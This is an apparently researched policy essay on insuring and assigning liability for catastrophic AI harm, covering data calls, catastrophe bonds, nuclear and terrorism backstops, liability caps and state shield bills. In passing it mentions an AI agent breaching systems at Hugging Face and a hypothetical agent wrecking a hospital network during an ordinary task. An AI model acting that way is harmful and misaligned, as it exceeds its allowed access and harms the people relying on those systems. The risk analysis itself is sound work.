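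Carpenter and colleagues use "dark speculation" for the wider activity of writing detailed accounts of disasters that have not happened and working out their consequences. Some of the same group argue in an earlier theoretical paper that this would be worthwhile even if the damage estimates were noisy, because a detailed account prompts people to think of countermeasures, some of which they can adopt straight away. That seems right, and the benefit doesn't depend on anyone knowing the odds. RAND, a research organisation, has already run war games in which people lose control of an AI system, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that these do not produce systematic estimates of losses.

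They also expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. This is harder to accept, because an insurer answering the Treasury's question assumes that the attack has happened, so it would estimate a cost for an absurd scenario just as it would for a likely one. The exercise could reduce exaggeration about damage, but a large official figure for an improbable disaster might well frighten people more.

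### A data call for AI

Trout and colleagues similarly suggest that the Federal Insurance Office include AI catastrophes in the existing terrorism exercise. The existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be much larger than most terrorist attacks, spread worldwide and set one another off, but they argue that insurers already have to think about many of the consequences, such as an epidemic or a huge cyberattack.

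The exercise would handle accumulation well, because the Treasury asks each company for its total losses from one event across all departments. It could also reveal silent cover, because insurers hold their own policy wordings. It would help to ask each company what it would owe if courts decided that its policies cover the AI's actions, and what it would owe if they decided otherwise. The difference between the two totals would show how much of the insured loss depends on court rulings.

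The exercise would share some weaknesses with hurricane models. Errors that insurers make independently tend to cancel out across 700 companies. If the companies were all the same size and each was typically wrong by as much as its whole estimate, the total would be off by only about 4%. But if most of them used the same vendor's model, a mistake in that model would carry through to the total. Carpenter and colleagues mention that Moody's is developing a commercial tool to sort the losses into the Treasury's categories.

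The scenario's assumptions also limit which losses are considered, as the largest earthquake allowed in the Japanese models did. In the earlier example, where 1,000 firms each lose $10,000 an hour and cover starts from the ninth hour, a 168-hour outage costs insurers $1.6 billion. A two-week outage costs $3.28 billion, but no one would calculate that if the Treasury had assumed a week. One office writing one scenario a year would need a long time to build anything like a catalogue. It could at least start from real events, as Boyd and Bannister advise, and estimate what the Hugging Face breach would have cost if the agent had gone on to wreck the systems it entered.

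AI exclusions could make insurers' reported losses a poor measure of the harm from an AI disaster. The terrorism exercise mostly avoids this problem because the terrorism programme requires insurers to offer terrorism cover. Insurers have no such duty for AI. If they exclude AI from most policies over the next few years, each could truthfully report a small loss from an AI disaster that ruined thousands of uninsured businesses. The reported total would fall every year as exclusions spread, which could be mistaken for progress. The Treasury would have to ask about uninsured harm too, but insurers know much less about losses they don't cover.

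### Reading a probability from the bond's price

The data call estimates the cost of a catastrophe but not its probability, which the price of a traded bond might help estimate. Suppose an AI catastrophe bond sold at a 12% coupon. If investors want between two and seven times the expected loss, the price implies an expected loss between 1.7% and 6%. That range is much narrower than the one the forecasters gave, and it comes from people with money at stake.

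The price of an AI catastrophe bond would be a less precise estimate of risk than it appears. Hurricane bond investors barely changed their prices after RMS updated its model, so they were not taking their odds from a model, and investors in AI bonds might not either. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought AI bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But buyers might also stay away because the payout trigger was unclear or they already owned too many technology shares.

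The price would also not reflect the risk of the worst disasters, because a bond pays out only if courts, banks and the bond's managers are still working afterwards. An investor who feared human extinction would have no reason to ask for a higher coupon to cover that risk, since nobody would be left to collect it.

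## Liability caps and government backstops for AI

Investors in a catastrophe bond can lose only what they put in. A liability cap, a legal limit on what a company must pay for the harm it causes, gives an AI developer and its insurers similar protection. If the cap is $16 billion, an insurer can price the cover without knowing whether the worst disaster would cost $50 billion or $5 trillion. It still has to estimate how often disasters happen and how large the moderate ones are. Losses above the cap fall on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government has promised a backstop, which pays losses above what private insurers cover.

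Congress has made arrangements of this kind for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks, and most proposals for AI borrow from one or the other.

### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act became law in 1957, after private insurers declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the ceiling on each plant's liability helped attract private investment.

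If an accident does $5 billion of damage to people and property around a nuclear plant, the plant's own insurers pay the first $500 million. That requirement was $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, including those not involved in the accident, then share the other $4.5 billion, which is about $47 million per reactor.

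Owners can owe at most $158 million per reactor in this second layer, or about $15 billion together. If a court finds that the damage may exceed that, it can add up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor, according to the NRC. With this surcharge and the first $500 million, the total is a little over $16 billion.

No fund holds the $15 billion in advance. Reactor owners promise to pay it after an accident, in yearly installments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the yearly maximum at $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million for each one would take more than six years. The limit protects the owners' finances, but victims might have to wait for compensation.

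Under the Price-Anderson Act, the plant's owner owes nothing above $16 billion. Congress has promised only to consider further relief, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the act does not specify where the money would come from. If an accident did $50 billion of damage, about $34 billion would depend on a vote. For large reactors, calling Price-Anderson a federal backstop, as many people do, therefore overstates the government's commitment. So does CSIS's statement that the government "stands behind" the two private layers.

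No American accident has reached the second layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $70 million.

The US cap on liability for a nuclear accident depends on how many reactors are in the scheme and how much Congress thought each owner could afford, with an inflation adjustment every five years. It isn't based on an estimate of the worst accident, so errors in a catastrophe model don't affect it, but it also doesn't indicate how much harm to expect. If a third of the reactors closed, the cap would drop by about $5 billion, even though an accident at one of the remaining reactors could do just as much harm as before.

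### Terrorist attacks

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 helps insurers rather than the company that caused the harm. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government shares their losses from a large attack. Under Congress's 2019 renewal of the programme, an insurer's deductible is 20% of its previous year's premiums from the relevant kinds of cover. If an attack costs the insurance industry more than $200 million, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above its deductible.

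Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion of those premiums last year and receives $1.2 billion in claims from an attack. It pays the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The Treasury pays the other $800 million.

If the industry's losses stay below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums, as Carpenter and colleagues explain. Businesses in general therefore pay for a moderate attack, while taxpayers bear more of the cost of a very large one. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything further. If all of the $240 billion loss in the Treasury's nuclear scenario were insured, $140 billion of it would go unpaid.

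Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that the programme has made private terrorism insurance more robust. Trout and colleagues, in a report on insuring AI agents, warn that the programme works as a subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Their criticism has some merit, because the government charges insurers nothing in advance for the backstop. It is hard to judge how much harm this does, because there has been no attack on the scale of September 11 since the programme began.

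The existing act would cover few AI disasters. It applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it might help if terrorists used AI to attack a power grid. It would not help if an AI agent wrecked a hospital network while trying to finish an ordinary task, because nobody would have intended to coerce the public or the government.

### How much harm lies above the ceiling

In the four-event example from the first section, a $20 billion ceiling left 22% of the expected loss with victims or taxpayers, all of it from event D. If the modeller had never thought of D, the modelled cost of the ceiling to the public would have been zero.

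The fat-tailed formula that Kousky and Cooke use for disaster losses gives a more general result. Suppose every disaster costs at least m, and the chance that one costs more than x is

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α.

A smaller α means a fatter tail. The average loss per disaster is αm/(α − 1). If the ceiling is C, the average amount above it is m^α C^(1−α)/(α − 1), counting disasters below the ceiling as zero. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the expected loss above the ceiling:

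(m/C)^(α−1)/α.

The table uses a smallest disaster of $1 billion and a ceiling of $16 billion, close to the nuclear one.

| α | Average loss per disaster | Average below the ceiling | Average above the ceiling | Share above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $1.94 billion | $0.06 billion | 3% |
| 1.5 | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 17% |
| 1.2 | $6.0 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion | 48% |
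| 1 | Infinite | $3.8 billion | Infinite | – |

The third column shows why insurers like a ceiling. Their average loss only doubles from the thinnest tail in the table to the fattest, so a large error in α causes a fairly small error in the price. The same error affects the government much more. If the model assumes an α of 2 and the true value is 1.2, the insurers' average loss per disaster is 1.6 times what they expected, while the average loss above the ceiling is 46 times what the government expected.

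Experience would be slow to correct a wrong estimate of the tail exponent α. If α were 2, one disaster in 256 would pass the ceiling, and if it were 1.2, one in 28 would. Safety work aims to prevent AI disasters from ever becoming numerous enough to show which value is right.

Real losses cannot be infinite. If the largest possible loss were $10 trillion and α were 1, about 63% of the expected loss would lie above the $16 billion ceiling. Nobody has measured α for AI catastrophes, so a legislature that set a ceiling today would not know whether it was excluding 3% of the expected loss from liability or most of it.

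The ceiling does not protect insurers from errors in the estimated frequency of disasters. If disasters happen five times as often as expected, the insurers' yearly cost is five times as high, as it would be for investors in an AI catastrophe bond.

### Developers that cannot pay

A developer can't pay more than it has, so its liability is already capped in practice. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay what a court might order. Reddy writes in an essay on nuclear insurance that once the possible damages exceed everything a company owns, spending more to prevent them saves it nothing.

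Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $250 million of harm a year on average, so it is well worth buying. The table shows how much a developer would save by buying it.

| Developer's position | Most it could lose | Average yearly saving | Worth $100 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of assets, no legal ceiling | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
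| $131 billion of assets, no legal ceiling | $50 billion | $250 million | Yes |
| $131 billion of assets, $16 billion ceiling | $16 billion | $80 million | No |
| $10 billion of assets, compulsory insurance of $16 billion at a price that reflects the safeguard | $16 billion | $80 million | No |

A $16 billion liability cap would not change the smaller developer's incentives, but it would remove the larger one's reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would bring the smaller developer closer to buying it, but only if the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium. If the insurer charged every developer the same, the safeguard would not reduce the developer's premium, and insurance would make things worse.

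These sums leave out reputation and conscience, which also give developers reasons to be careful. They also treat everything a company owns as available to victims. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, for example, could make its practical cap much lower than the $131 billion it has on hand.

Contracts can also cap liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to 12 months of that customer's fees, according to research cited by CSIS. A firm that pays $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000, even if a faulty answer cost it $10 million. The cap does not apply to people outside the contract whom the system harms. But Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

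### When insurance makes companies safer

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope insurers will act as private regulators, inspecting developers and charging them more for bad practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects past cases for and against this idea. In some, insurers paid for safety research, audited customers, enforced safety codes or lobbied for stricter laws. In others, they undercut each other's prices to win business, or helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance and hiding information.

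Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent harm outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Insurance can help more when something already distorts the company's choices, such as an inability to pay, a race against competitors or an expectation that the government will step in. It can help less with small risks and with products that hurt their buyers, who can go elsewhere. Insurance should therefore do the most good for catastrophes that hurt third parties.

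Trout argues that frontier AI has many of these distortions. Safety research is expensive, and rivals benefit from it without paying for it. Companies believe they must win market share to survive. A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of them all. Young companies backed by venture capital also tend to be overconfident.

But Trout concludes that the insurance market won't produce the benefit by itself, and that requiring every AI company to hold a small amount of cover would do little good. Trout instead recommends requiring a few large developers to hold cover only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, would cover all these developers. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, since that would only move money within the company.

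A single insurer avoids one of the problems with hurricane insurance, because it has no rivals who might push the price of catastrophe cover towards zero in quiet years. But every developer's premium would depend on its judgement, and no competitor would be there to notice a mistake. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

### Five ways to divide the bill

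Trout has also proposed a liability rule for the most serious AI accidents, modelled on nuclear power. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. It would be exclusive, so they could sue only the developer, not the business that used the system. It would also be capped, and the developer would have to carry insurance up to the cap. The rule would cover near misses that could easily have become catastrophes, as well as actual accidents.

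Such a rule would settle in advance many disputes like those insurers had over wording and blame after Katrina and September 11. But if the harm passed the ceiling, victims couldn't recover the rest from the hospital or bank that had relied on the model. Victims would also have to show that the model caused the harm. Reddy points out that causation is fairly easy to show when a reactor leaks and much harder when a model's answers contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps.

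*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes that developers be required to buy private liability insurance, that an industry pool absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and that the federal government reinsure the rare, very large ones. Taxpayers would pay sooner than under the nuclear scheme, which uses its industry pool for catastrophes. Katrina's cost to federal flood insurance, one of the proposal's precedents, is a reason for caution.

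CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but delay it until the government has collected data on AI incidents. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars would pay out before any federal money. Congress would also define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event, so that courts don't spend years deciding whether the scheme applies.

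Waiting for data is sensible for the lower layers but would help much less with the federal one, because a database of small incidents can't show how often a catastrophe will happen or how large it will be. CSIS also argues that an unused backstop would cost nothing. The government would pay nothing out, but the promise might still lead developers to take more risks, and thirty years without a payout would not show that the government had taken on little risk.

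The nuclear pool has 95 reactors, while an AI pool would have perhaps five large developers. To raise $20 billion, each developer would have to pay $4 billion, about 25 times what an owner owes for one reactor. Anthropic could probably pay that in an ordinary year, but after an AI disaster, customers and investors might desert all five developers at once.

Another proposal, published by Lawfare, would make developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, which would give each a reason to watch the others. It is modeled on state guaranty funds like Florida's. After Hurricane Andrew, Florida's fund raised its levy, and the increase ruined an insurer that had survived the storm. With only five developers, one failure would be more likely to cause another.

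Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn against broad legal shields for AI companies, though they accept that limits may be justified where courts would often blame a company wrongly. They think the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to strangers. They argue that liability suits a risk nobody can measure, because compensation is set after the harm and automatically matches its size. They compare liability to a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do. A tax on AI risk would need an estimate in advance, which they consider infeasible. Insurance can't replace liability either, because a company that expects never to pay for a harm has no reason to insure against it.

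Under liability, the developer still has to estimate the risk in advance to set its safety budget. It knows its systems best but also gains most from a low estimate. Liability also has no force beyond what the developer can pay. Weil has suggested elsewhere that courts could award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. For instance, a court might make OpenAI pay damages for the catastrophe that could have followed the Hugging Face breach. The developer would then face damages while it could still pay them, but the court would have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody knows.

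### A mutual owned by developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers set up a mutual insurer. With their own money at stake, the members would enforce safety standards, review each other's incidents and pay jointly for safety research. The proposal's case against relying on the courts is that they are slow and ill-equipped, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement between lawyers instead of an expert investigation.

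Trout and colleagues earlier pointed to America's first mutual fire insurer, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. Its members lived close together, so each had a direct interest in preventing fires in the others' houses. AI developers have a similar interest in each other's safety, since a disaster at one could lead to restrictions on all of them.

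A mutual with five members would not spread the risk much. If each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, the average cost would be $1 billion a year, but about one year in 20 would cost at least $20 billion. The members would mostly be agreeing on how to split the bill afterward. The main benefit would come from inspection, but the members are competitors and may not want rivals to examine their unreleased models. A cautious developer might also leave rather than pay for a reckless one's mistakes, which is a good reason to make membership compulsory.

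### Bills that would shield developers

Legislators have also proposed to remove some liability outright. The narrowest of these proposals is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors its system makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish the system's test results, limitations and governing instructions, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new fault. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

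The RISE Act has no dollar ceiling on liability and would not protect a developer whose model helped someone build a weapon. It could have a large effect if a model gave doctors slightly wrong medical advice for a year. Patients could still sue their doctors, so the loss would move to malpractice insurers. The American Institute of Physics tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

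The Illinois General Assembly considered a much broader shield in *SB3444*. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. Fortune (2026) reports that critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, and that the protection extends to harms involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

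OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's head of state policy called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the last action on record. In July the governor signed a different law, which requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

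Illinois's SB 3444 would have done the opposite of a liability cap. Under Price-Anderson, the industry pays the first $16 billion and the public bears the rest. Under the Illinois bill, a careless developer would have owed the full cost of a disaster that did $900 million of property damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion.

The next table applies the main schemes to a $100 billion disaster, assuming the developer was careless but not reckless and could pay $30 billion.

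| Scheme | Paid by the developer, its insurers and other developers | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, no ceiling | $30 billion | $70 billion, for victims |
| Copy of Price-Anderson | About $16 billion | About $84 billion, for victims unless Congress pays |
| CSIS's layers, with a $20 billion pool | $20.5 billion | $79.5 billion, for the government |
| Joint liability of all developers | $100 billion, if the others can pay | Nothing |
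| Illinois SB 3444 | Nothing | $100 billion, for victims |

The order depends on how much the developer can pay. If it could pay only $2 billion, victims would get eight times as much under a copy of Price-Anderson as under ordinary liability. The nuclear model therefore appeals most to people who expect developers to be unable to pay, and least to those who want the company that caused the harm to pay in full.

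Some states have proposed or enacted a compromise between a liability shield and full liability, giving developers some legal protection if their systems pass an outside check. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would presume that the developer of a verified system is not liable unless there is clear and convincing evidence of misconduct or concealment. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, which will give verification some weight in court from 2027, according to CSIS. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the verifiers would lose nothing if they were wrong, whereas an insurer would have to pay. CSIS answers that the states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they verify. Neither state's approach would make the risk of a catastrophe easier to estimate, and mistakenly certifying a dangerous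 system would reduce its developer's liability.

### The federal government's position

The Treasury would probably run any federal backstop. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that its secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC in September 2026 that the government would not take over AI developers' responsibility. He was responding to labs that, he said, were warning of an extinction risk while asking for protection from lawsuits.

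The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but it is unclear whether existing law is adequate. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be.

A government that refuses to promise money in advance may still pay after a catastrophe. After September 11, Congress protected the airlines and compensated victims, although it had promised neither. If AI developers expect similar help, they already have a backstop, with no deductible, no industry pool and no surcharge to recover the cost.
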